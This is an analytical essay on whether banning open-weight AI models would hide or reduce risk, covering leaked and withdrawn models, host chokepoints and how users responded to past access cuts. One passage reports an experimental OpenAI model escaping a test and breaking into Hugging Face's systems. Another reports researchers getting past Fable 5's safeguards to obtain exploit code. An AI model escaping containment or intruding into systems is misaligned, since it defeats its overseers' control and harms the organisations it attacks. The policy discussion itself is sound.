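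If defenders catch hardly anyone to begin with, with b = 0.05 and a = 0.04, then 95 projects succeed before the ban and about 86 succeed after a ban that stops the same ten people. On this narrow measure, the ban is worth having if it stops just over one person in a hundred.

A ban might also take useful tools away from defenders. Suppose this makes each remaining project 10% more harmful, perhaps because victims take longer to notice an attack. That multiplies the left-hand side of the inequality by 1.1 and raises both thresholds.

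| Illustrative case | b | a | Share the ban must stop | Share if each remaining project does a tenth more harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders catch a fair number now | 0.30 | 0.10 | 22% | 29% |
| Defenders catch hardly anyone now | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1% | 10% |

The two rows differ mostly because defenders could see more in one case than in the other before the ban. A ban hides little from defenders if they could already see little. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Someone who makes such images offline at home is about as well hidden before a ban as after it.

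This is a problem for many opponents of a ban, who also stress that open weights run privately and beyond anyone's control. The more true that is, the lower b must be, and the less a ban could hide. The argument works best for harmful users who currently rent an open-weight model from a law-abiding cloud company and would move to a less law-abiding one under a ban.

Some blocked users, such as a would-be fraudster who finds Kimi too much trouble, might open an account with a closed provider instead, which would probably raise the chance of catching them. When a is higher than b, the threshold is negative, and the ban reduces harm even if nobody gives up.

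Supporters of restriction have the most to say about the size of q. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls a ban on all open models a "terrible idea" but wants to outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. He accepts that this would drive the failed models underground. He thinks that is fine, because ordinary companies and users would then find them about as attractive as stolen credit cards. He also doubts that criminals could get them so easily, since people download weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, all of which American law can reach. He sees offshore facilities as the real gap and would try to close it by cooperating with China.

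His point about servers is strong for a model the size of Kimi K3 and much weaker for one that fits on a laptop. His point about ordinary users is partly irrelevant, because q includes only people who would do harm, so a bank that drops a banned model does not add to q. The effect of a ban depends on how many harmful users are dabblers who would try something if it were easy. A ban would probably deter many of them but very few professionals.

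That is a problem for the arithmetic, which treats all projects as equally harmful. If the ban stops 40 dabblers who together would have done 5% of the damage, the figure to compare with the threshold is 5%. Such a ban would fail the test in the first row of the table and pass it in the second, unless defenders also lost their tools.

Defenders have relied on an open model to investigate an attack. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, but they blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, as JP Schnapper-Casteras describes in an article for the Atlantic Council. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that restricting a defender's tools gains almost nothing against an attacker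 who has switched the restrictions off. Stout adds that billions of devices need help with jobs like spotting phishing messages, and that $200-a-month subscriptions to closed models are too expensive a way to provide it.

An exemption for security teams would cover a case like Hugging Face's but would do little for those devices. Stout's jobs might not need the strongest models, though, so a narrow ban could leave them unaffected. It is unclear whether a tenth is the right order of magnitude. That estimate matters a lot in the second row, where lost tools account for nearly all of the 10% threshold. There, the case against the ban is mainly that it weakens defence, and has little to do with hiding risk.

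### Three other arguments against a ban

Opponents usually present the argument about hidden risk alongside others that would stand or fall separately.

The most common objection is that a ban would harm competition. Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* describes open models as the only counterweight to a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI. Stout thinks a ban would legally protect a few American companies from competition. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares them with the steep American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote on 22 July that nearly half the founders Y Combinator had surveyed used open-weight models in their products.

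These harms fall on people who obey the ban, so they are greatest when most people comply, whereas hidden risk comes from people who evade it. A ban could cause both, since most start-ups would comply and most criminals wouldn't. But the number of start-ups that would lose access is not evidence that dangerous activity would become harder to detect.

Another argument is that a ban would help China. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) likewise argues that the United States should build safer open models or risk ceding the field. This is a strong objection to a ban on American releases, but it hardly applies to a ban on Chinese imports, which concern about China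 can just as easily support. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the free models to Huawei's telecoms strategy: "Give the weights away, sell the stack around it, own the dependency." Both arguments are about which country gains influence, and that concern would remain even if regulators could see every use of every model.

Finally, some people regard publishing weights as a right, and in the United States they base this claim on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In a submission to the government described in Lawfare, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla cited cases that treated source code as speech, and warned that courts might apply the First Amendment to export controls on publishing weights. Another Lawfare article goes further and argues that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". In *A First Amendment Approach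 to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

A right of this kind would count against a ban even if the ban prevented a lot of harm. Ordinary statutes may also obstruct a ban. Stout points out that the emergency powers law a president would probably use exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

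## Whether published weights can be contained

The argument that a ban hides risk assumes that nobody can recall published weights. Several companies have tried, sometimes within hours of a release. Copies survived every time, but many were on the servers of ordinary companies subject to court orders.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could ask for the weights if they agreed to a non-commercial licence. Meta approved requests case by case. This was much closer to the restricted access some people now propose for dangerous models than to an open release.

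The restriction lasted a week. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the complete set on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that it spread quickly. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it. It has no central server to shut down, and everyone who finishes a download can become a new source. One user asked Meta to add the link to its LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

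Meta responded with copyright notices. On 20 March Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. Other users had made hundreds of copies, and Meta's agent wrote that most of them infringed just as much, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403. Meta also asked Hugging Face to take down a page offering LLaMA. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero posted the platform's public notice, which invited both sides to comment publicly.

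Meta got 403 projects removed from a major website with a single letter. But the LLaMA weights had already been on BitTorrent for 17 days, and Meta had nobody there to write to. The notices made LLaMA harder to find, but people who had already downloaded it kept their copies.

People soon made the copies more useful. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest LLaMA on an ordinary laptop by rounding its weights to four bits each. Llama.cpp became one of the standard ways to run open-weight models at home.

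The early misuse that came to light was fairly minor, though nobody could count what people were doing on their own machines. In a letter to Meta that June, published by the US Senate (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also pointed out that LLaMA would write a note from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Another of their examples, Stanford's chatbot Alpaca, did not depend on the leak, because Stanford had a research licence for the weights, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*.

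We can't tell how well a long campaign against the leaked copies would have worked, because Meta released the next version with downloadable weights on 18 July 2023, under its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023). Most people then had little reason to look for the leaked version. By early 2025 developers had built at least 100,000 models on the Llama series, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. Most of those models presumably used weights that Meta had released deliberately.

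The same Just Security article recommends giving only vetted researchers full access to higher-risk models, including all their components. LLaMA is a bad precedent for that. Meta's vetting may have been light, since the senators had to ask how many researchers it had approved and on what criteria. But even with careful vetting, any one of the many people who receive the file can leak it. The senators suggested a safer arrangement, in which researchers use the model in a restricted environment run by the developer.

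### Models withdrawn after release

Microsoft has twice withdrawn a model it had published on purpose. In April 2024 its researchers released WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

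The other withdrawal is better documented. On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. Ten days later it deleted the larger version's weights along with the code. Microsoft wrote on the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". According to a notice on PyPI (2025), a software distribution site, a user had already saved the code and weights, and published both as a backup. Unofficial code for fine-tuning the model appeared two days after the deletion.

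People were still downloading the withdrawn model in May 2026. One compressed copy, cstr's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, had 1,890 downloads in a month. It is one of several copies, but that is a small number for Hugging Face. The withdrawal may well have put off casual users, though there is no earlier figure for comparison. It did not stop people who wanted the model and knew how to search for it.

A bigger test came in May 2025, when Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, banned models made to imitate real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* treats the ban as a serious setback for people who make pornography of others without consent. Users then organised to save the models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual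 AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them, and that others remained after later removals.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites for image models advertised for purposes that the major sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, mostly for sexual images or copyrighted characters. One of the eight sites, CivArchive, indexes models from other sites and publishes no content rules. It listed 8,318 of the models, and 997 of those (12%) had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive.

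The study did not count the models that vanished everywhere, so the 12% is not the share of banned models that survive. That share could be much higher or much lower.

CivArchive keeps its archived files mainly on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 942 collections belonging to 424 accounts. About four-fifths of the collections had a blank description or none, which makes them harder for moderators to notice. This apparent refuge from moderation therefore depended heavily on a few hundred accounts at one mainstream company. Civitai's experience is good evidence that a single site cannot contain a model while other sites still accept it, but much weaker evidence that a law binding every large host at once would fail.

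A legal demand seems to work faster, at least against people who can be identified. In May 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a free software project, about modified Llama models it was distributing. Heretic deleted them from every collection it controlled, according to AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. It then opened a mirror of the project in Germany and started working on ways to keep its other models available without depending on any one host.

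### The comparison with encryption

Opponents of restrictions often cite the American fight over encryption in the 1990s. Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, lists encryption among the technologies that Washington was too quick to try to prohibit, and notes that the fight never led to an outright ban.

In the 1990s, Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but the government controlled exports and for most of the decade classed strong encryption software as a munition. American companies could usually sell abroad only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used a network of university computers to find one in three and a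 half hours.

US export rules did not keep encryption software inside the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email with long keys, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules covered software but not printed books, so PGP's developers published the source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

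The Clinton administration lifted most of the export controls on encryption in January 2000. American companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and a 1999 survey led by George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Internet shopping also needed strong encryption, and some judges had started to treat source code as protected speech.

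The controls had a large effect while they lasted, but mostly on ordinary people. Someone abroad who wanted strong encryption could get PGP, while millions of others used the weak encryption that came with their American web browsers. For a government that wanted to read a lot of foreign traffic, this was a partial success. The same outcome would be nearly useless with AI models, because ordinary users are not the ones planning attacks.

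Export restrictions on encryption, meant to help American intelligence, were also still making ordinary web traffic less secure fifteen years after the government relaxed them. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick some modern browsers and websites into falling back on the old export-grade keys.

The comparison fails on an important point because encryption is mostly published mathematics. A good programmer can write a strong encryption program from a textbook, and programmers in dozens of countries did. Training a leading model like Kimi K3 costs so much that only a few companies can do it. A government with authority over those companies can stop a model from becoming public, which it could never have done with encryption. But the US government lacks that authority over Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models play much the same role as the 805 foreign encryption products did.

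Size also affects how easily published files can be contained. PGP's source code filled a few books, while Kimi K3's files would fill about half a billion pages, at one byte per printed character and 3,000 characters per page. A more practical difference is that any personal computer of the 1990s could run PGP.

### What closing file-sharing sites achieved

Copyright enforcement is a better precedent for supporters of restriction. Films and songs are as easy to copy as weights, governments have tried hard to suppress the copies, and economists have measured the results.

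In January 2012 American authorities closed Megaupload, then one of the largest sites for pirated films. In *Gone in 60s* (2014), the economists Brett Danaher and Michael Smith compared countries where people had used the site heavily with countries where they had not. They estimated that the closure raised film studios' revenue from digital sales and rentals by 6.5% to 8.5%. The same films were still free elsewhere, so some people evidently found it easier to pay than to look for another source.

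Closing one site does not always work. Danaher and colleagues later studied British court orders that made internet providers block pirate sites. When the courts blocked only The Pirate Bay, in 2012, people went to other pirate sites and use of legal services did not rise. It did rise when the courts blocked 19 sites the following year. This fits what happened with Civitai. Restricting one host mostly moves the files elsewhere, while restricting many hosts at once makes some people give up.

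The piracy studies are a good guide to how a ban would affect start-ups and hobbyists, but a poor one for criminal groups. A person who stops pirating films has a cheap legal substitute and loses little by switching. An attacker has no legal substitute for a model that will help with an attack, and may be prepared to spend days looking for such a model.

### Whether hosts are a chokepoint

MacCarthy has the best reply to the claim that bans on open weights are unenforceable. As the journalist Tony Peng put the objection, an American ban would bind only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would simply download the weights. MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Many governments banned guns anyway, and he thinks the public is much safer for it. They also outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material,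 knowing that some people will break these laws.

The rest of MacCarthy's case depends on the platforms and cloud companies that American law can reach. He would also require any model sold in the United States, open or closed, to pass American safety tests, which would give foreign developers a reason to comply. He thinks China might help with offshore hosts because it already cooperates with the United States against child abuse networks and online scam centres.

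Copyright infringement and abuse images are better comparisons than guns, because each extra gun has to be made in a factory or a workshop, while a file costs nothing to copy. LLaMA spread over BitTorrent, and its smallest version ran on laptops, so MacCarthy also goes too far in writing that bad actors "would have to" use a platform or a cloud company. Even an enormous model is not hard to move. Kimi K3's files total about 1.56 terabytes, according to Featherless' *How to run Kimi K3 locally*, and would take roughly three and a half hours to download on a fast, one-gigabit-per-second home connection.

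Running the model is much harder than downloading it, especially if the model is large. A computer needs to hold all of a model's weights in memory to run it quickly. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes 4 gigabytes and one with a trillion takes 500.

| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits each | Roughly what can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, smallest version | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
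| Muse Glimmer (Meta, 2026) | 30 billion | 15 GB | A gaming PC or a good laptop |
| LLaMA, largest version | 65 billion | 33 GB | An expensive desktop |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | About 120 billion | 60 GB | One data-centre chip |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | A large server |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips |

These sizes are for the weights alone, and a working model needs some extra memory on top.

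Hosts are not a chokepoint for the models in the first three rows, because someone can download one once, disconnect from the internet and run it for years. These small models are also improving. Willison (2026) describes Muse Glimmer as aimed at what he wants from a model on his own machine, including completing multi-step tasks by itself.

Kimi K3 can run on one machine with eight B300 chips, but such a machine costs too much for many teams to own, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide by the hardware rental company Vast.ai. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the machine has about 2.3 terabytes. Because of the cost, most people who use a model this large will either pay a company to run it for them or rent the bare machine.

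*Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on the model's Hugging Face page, proposes a slower and cheaper way to run K3, on an old server with two AMD processors and a lot of ordinary memory. This could work because K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which is divided into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion at a time, or about 52 gigabytes. The proposed server can read at most about 410 gigabytes per second from memory, so it could generate at most about eight tokens per second.

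That is fast enough for a conversation, so someone who wants to ask K3 how to make something dangerous could put up with it. But an automated attack on a network may use millions of tokens, and ten million would take two weeks. Control over hosts would therefore limit large-scale automated hacking far more than it would limit a patient person with questions, which is a problem for anyone worried mainly about biological weapons.

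How easily a ban could be enforced also depends on the type of host. Commercial services offered K3 within days of its release, according to LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out*. They advertise which models they run, so a regulator could easily find them and order them to stop. The same goes for image models, since Wang and colleagues found two companies offering access to 3,930 of the models in their study. A ban is harder to enforce through companies that rent out bare machines, because the customer decides what to load. These companies would have to inspect customers' machines, which most business customers would hate.

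Storage platforms have trouble recognising banned models. Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms share hashes of these models. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and identical files always have the same one, so a platform can spot an exact copy automatically. But any change to the file changes the hash, including compression or slight fine-tuning, which people often do for innocent reasons. A law would need platforms to recognise modified copies as well, which takes more work and will produce some mistakes.

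Compression also moves some models out of the hosts' reach by making them small enough to run without a server. The largest LLaMA takes 130 gigabytes at sixteen bits per parameter, which requires a server, but only 33 gigabytes at four bits. Kimi K3 has less room to shrink because Moonshot already publishes it at about four bits. Rounding it to two bits would reduce it to around 700 gigabytes, still too large for a desktop, and would probably make it noticeably worse.

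Progress in small models is the bigger threat to the chokepoint. If small models keep catching up as fast as Epoch AI estimated, a gaming PC may be able to do next summer whatever K3 can do on eight B300s today. Restricting hosts would then delay the spread of these capabilities by about a year, unless governments also blocked publication of the small successors.

Foreign hosts weaken a ban further. Moonshot sells access to its own models from China, where an American order has no force. Washington could apply pressure through payment companies, which worked on Civitai, but a determined customer can usually find another way to pay. Beijing might well offer the cooperation MacCarthy hopes for if a model gave good instructions for making a virus, but it seems to have little reason to help suppress a model that Washington objects to mainly because Americans prefer it to American ones.

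### Models already published and models still to come

A small model that is already public is basically impossible to contain. A law could push it off the main platforms and out of respectable products, but anyone who really wanted it could still get it and run it unobserved.

Use of the very largest published models can be partly contained, even though the files can't be recalled, because running them quickly takes hardware that most people rent. A rule binding every major cloud company would make automated misuse slower and more expensive until smaller models became as capable. It would do little to stop a well-funded group with its own servers, and nothing to stop a foreign government.

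Developers can keep the weights of future models private. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, less than two weeks after LLaMA leaked, and sold access to it without releasing the weights, which have apparently never become public. An employee or a hacker could still steal private weights, but keeping them private has worked far better than any attempt to recover weights that were already public.

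A government that wants to contain a dangerous model has to act before the weights are published. WizardLM 2 was public for only a few hours, but that was long enough for people to copy it. The government also needs authority over the developer, and for the strongest open-weight models in December 2026, the Chinese government has that authority.

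## Whether blocked users stop or go elsewhere

A ban can be useful even if some copies of a model survive, as long as enough people don't bother to look for one. It is hard to guess how many would look, but there is some evidence from the several times governments and companies have cut people off from an AI system at short notice.

Most of these cases involve closed services, so they are only an analogy for a ban on open weights. Someone who loses a closed service has to stop, get round the block or use something else. Someone who has already downloaded a model can also keep using it despite the ban. The cases therefore probably understate how many people would keep using a model that was already public. They are a better guide to how people who use open-weight models through a cloud company would respond, since a ban on hosting would cut off their access in much the same way.

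### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular AI model.

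The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government sent it after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

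Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone but kept its other models running. It then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) has the best data on what users did in the meantime. Anthropic's programming tool can add a line to a programmer's work naming the model that helped. Hua searched for these lines in public GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and found 297 programmers who had used Fable during its first three days and 8,908 others who had used the older Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable.

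While Fable was available, 82.3% of the first group's Claude-labelled pull requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. So most of the work Hua could see moved to a somewhat weaker model from the same company, which could also monitor its use.

People will probably obey a ban if a legal substitute works nearly as well, and the programmers seem to have lost very little during the suspension. They each opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable came out and 5.0 during the suspension. The share that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available, a difference small enough to be chance.

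These percentages cover only work labelled as Claude's, so a programmer who switched to a Chinese model would have dropped out of them. As a partial check, Hua reports that the share of the group's pull requests with Claude labels was 16.5% in Fable's first three days and fell back to its pre-release level of 6.7% during the suspension. But nobody can tell which tools, if any, the programmers used for the other 93%.

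After access returned, only 26.9% of the labelled pull requests named Fable. This could have happened without any loss of trust. Anthropic at first limited subscribers to using half their weekly allowance on Fable, and it had just released another model, Sonnet 5. One programmer's custom label, which didn't specify which Claude model had helped, also accounted for over a quarter of the group's labelled work in that period.

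### Whether the order helped open models

Many commentators thought the order drove people to open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that the market responded the next day, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. They add, "None of this was coincidence." The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) called open models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the Canadian company Cohere an "instant second source" for businesses.

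Training and testing a leading model takes months, so GLM-5.2 must have been nearly finished before the order. The order could have changed the launch date, and it certainly changed the advertising. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes a Z.ai post regretting that some frontier models "can suddenly become unavailable". Sources disagree on the release date. Graylin and Rosenwasser put it on 13 June, while *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post on the episode, dates the announcement to 16 June and the publication of the weights to 17 June.

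The same post has the most detailed usage figures, taken from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one account. The post concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers. The last column below adds up the post's figures for Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Week in June 2026 | Total tokens | Anthropic | GLM (Z.ai) | Five Chinese companies together |
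|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable 5 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15, Fable 5 released and withdrawn | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22, GLM-5.2 released | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

GLM did grow quickly, although the zeros can't be literal. The post's own daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total. But the Chinese companies' combined share hardly moved, so GLM may have taken as much from DeepSeek and Tencent as from anyone American. (In the last week about 5% of traffic went to companies that the post doesn't list, so the true Chinese share may have risen slightly.)

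The post measures Anthropic's decline from the week of Fable's launch, when many people were presumably trying it out. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic lost only 1.5 percentage points of share, and its traffic rose by more than a fifth because the whole market was growing.

The daily figures also weaken the claim that the order caused the switch. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable, GLM-5.1 handled 50 billion tokens, less than usual. Traffic to the two GLM models rose to 262 billion tokens on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced the new one, and to 600 billion on Wednesday. Some Fable users may have been waiting for a good enough replacement, but the timing fits an ordinary popular launch at least as well.

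The order probably gave Z.ai some free publicity and some customers, but its larger effect may be slower. Gordon quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who expected companies and governments to start exploring models from outside the United States. Governments take much longer than 19 days to choose a supplier for a national AI system, so neither dataset could have captured that effect.

### The longer rise of Chinese models

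Chinese models were already popular on OpenRouter before the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. According to Gordon, the four most-used models in the week of the order all came from Chinese companies. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise* (Park, 2026) cites a CNBC finding that American companies had sent at least 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February.

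These estimates are not very consistent. Asplund writes in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models were a small fraction of use until March and then passed 50%. The sources may cover different customers or models. But they agree that the share of Chinese models rose, and the rise began long before any American measure that could have pushed people towards them.

Price is the most obvious cause. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro when Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. Some developer tools also offered a MiniMax model for free for a while, which Dataconomy says inflated the model's token count. Programming also grew from 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to more than half during 2025, and agents (programs that carry out many steps by themselves) came to produce more than half of the output. An agent can use millions of tokens on one job, so a low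 price matters much more to its owner than to someone asking a few questions.

OpenRouter is also unrepresentative of the AI market. OpenAI, which makes the most popular chatbot in the world, had only 3.4% of the traffic there in early June. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude go straight to the developer, while OpenRouter attracts programmers who compare and switch between models. Tokens also measure volume rather than spending. Asplund estimates that the shift to cheaper models cut OpenRouter's revenue per token by about 60%.

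Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. The article cautions that a download doesn't necessarily lead to a product or to use by a business.

This evidence shows that many developers will move to a Chinese model when it is cheap and easy to reach, but it doesn't measure how many would move elsewhere because of a ban. A ban on hosting would make Chinese models somewhat harder to reach, since OpenRouter is an American company and would have to obey.

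### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data. The block lasted about four weeks. Italians could get around it with a VPN, which makes an internet connection appear to come from another country.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), published before the block ended, compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software on a given day fell by about half in Italy for two working days, then recovered. Other measures of their output showed no significant change.

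Kreitmeir and Raschky also found signs that people got round the block. Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 percentage points higher on the first working day than expected from searches in other countries, and about 21 points higher on average over the whole week. Use of Tor bridges, which hide a person's connection from censors, rose by about 9%. They concluded that programmers lost two days to finding a workaround and then carried on.

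People still cite the 50% figure, but Kreitmeir and Raschky have replaced the paper it came from. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) uses data on more than 36,000 users, adds Spain, and compares the four working days before the block with the four after it. It reports no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced users did slightly better without ChatGPT, perhaps because it had been giving them faulty code. Experienced users resolved somewhat fewer reported problems in their projects. Kreitmeir and Raschky now call the evidence on workarounds tentative, partly because they could not get daily figures for actual VPN use.

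Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period and reached a different answer. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the block. VPN searches rose and then returned to normal, and Bonabi and colleagues argue that workarounds and rival chatbots are unlikely to have changed the result much.

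If these findings are right, many Italians neither got round the ChatGPT block nor found a full replacement, even though a VPN costs a few euros and takes minutes to install. The 6.4% loss is an average over all developers, including those who never used ChatGPT, so the loss for people who had relied on it was presumably larger. Four weeks of data are more convincing than four days because software projects often take longer than a week.

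Neither team could see what individuals did. VPN searches could spike whether most users found a workaround or only a small minority did. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, so the same person may have stopped using ChatGPT at the office and continued at home.

### Models of real people on Civitai

Civitai's ban is the closest of these cases to a ban on open weights, because it covered files that people could download and keep. In 2023 the site had tried a weaker rule that allowed models of real people but forbade using them for sexual images, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), and its forum filled with complaints about removals. Such a rule can control what people post on the site, but not what they make with a model they have downloaded.

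*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found that 33,804 were adapters for imitating a real person. An adapter is a small file that changes what a larger model produces. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined the 100 most downloaded models that users had tagged as celebrities and found that 97 targeted identifiable women.

The roughly 5,000 models that users moved to Hugging Face after the ban in May 2025 are about 15% of the 33,804 models. This ratio is rough because the two numbers come from separate counts, and it leaves out models that went to other sites or into private collections. Users may also have moved the most popular models first, in which case that 15% would account for a much larger share of use.

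The 15% relates to how many models stayed easy to find in one place. It is very little evidence of how many people stopped making the images, which nobody seems to have measured.

Every Italian who wanted ChatGPT during the ban had to set up their own workaround, whereas on Civitai a few dedicated users moved the files and everyone else only had to find the new link. A ban on open weights can therefore fail even if nearly everyone makes little effort to get round it. As with pirated films, the ban's effect depends on how hard the new link is to find.

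### Bans at work and on government devices

Employers ban AI tools too, usually to keep staff from pasting confidential material into them. For the survey that Gomes cites, the research and advisory company Gartner questioned 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. It found that 69% of organisations suspected or knew of prohibited AI use.

The 69% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes organisations that only suspect employees of breaking the rule, and because it counts organisations rather than people. A company of 10,000 where one employee has broken the rule counts the same as one where half have. Gartner also predicts that more than 40% of companies will have a security or compliance incident from unauthorised AI by 2030, but this forecast is not evidence of today's rates.

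Workplace bans are probably easier to break than a law on hosting would be. An employee can open a forbidden chatbot on a phone because the service is still legal and available to everyone else, but couldn't do so if the provider had to shut down.

No agency appears to have published figures for its staff's use of DeepSeek before and after the early 2025 bans on government devices. Around the same time, Chinese models' share of the global market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek R1's release, according to RAND data reported by Reuters and cited in *Quantitative Analysis*. But civil servants' work devices are a tiny part of that market, so the bans could have worked without noticeably changing that share.

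In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app, which returned to the stores in April. During those two months, people who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone else could use the website. The suspension is therefore a poor test of how people respond when access is difficult.

### Ordinary users, companies and criminals

Ordinary users mostly use whatever is easiest to get. The Fable programmers had another Claude model available and kept working. Italians had to take a slightly annoying step to keep using ChatGPT, and it seems a fair number didn't. If Chinese open-weight models were banned, most American hobbyists would probably switch to an American model or keep using a Chinese one they had already downloaded.

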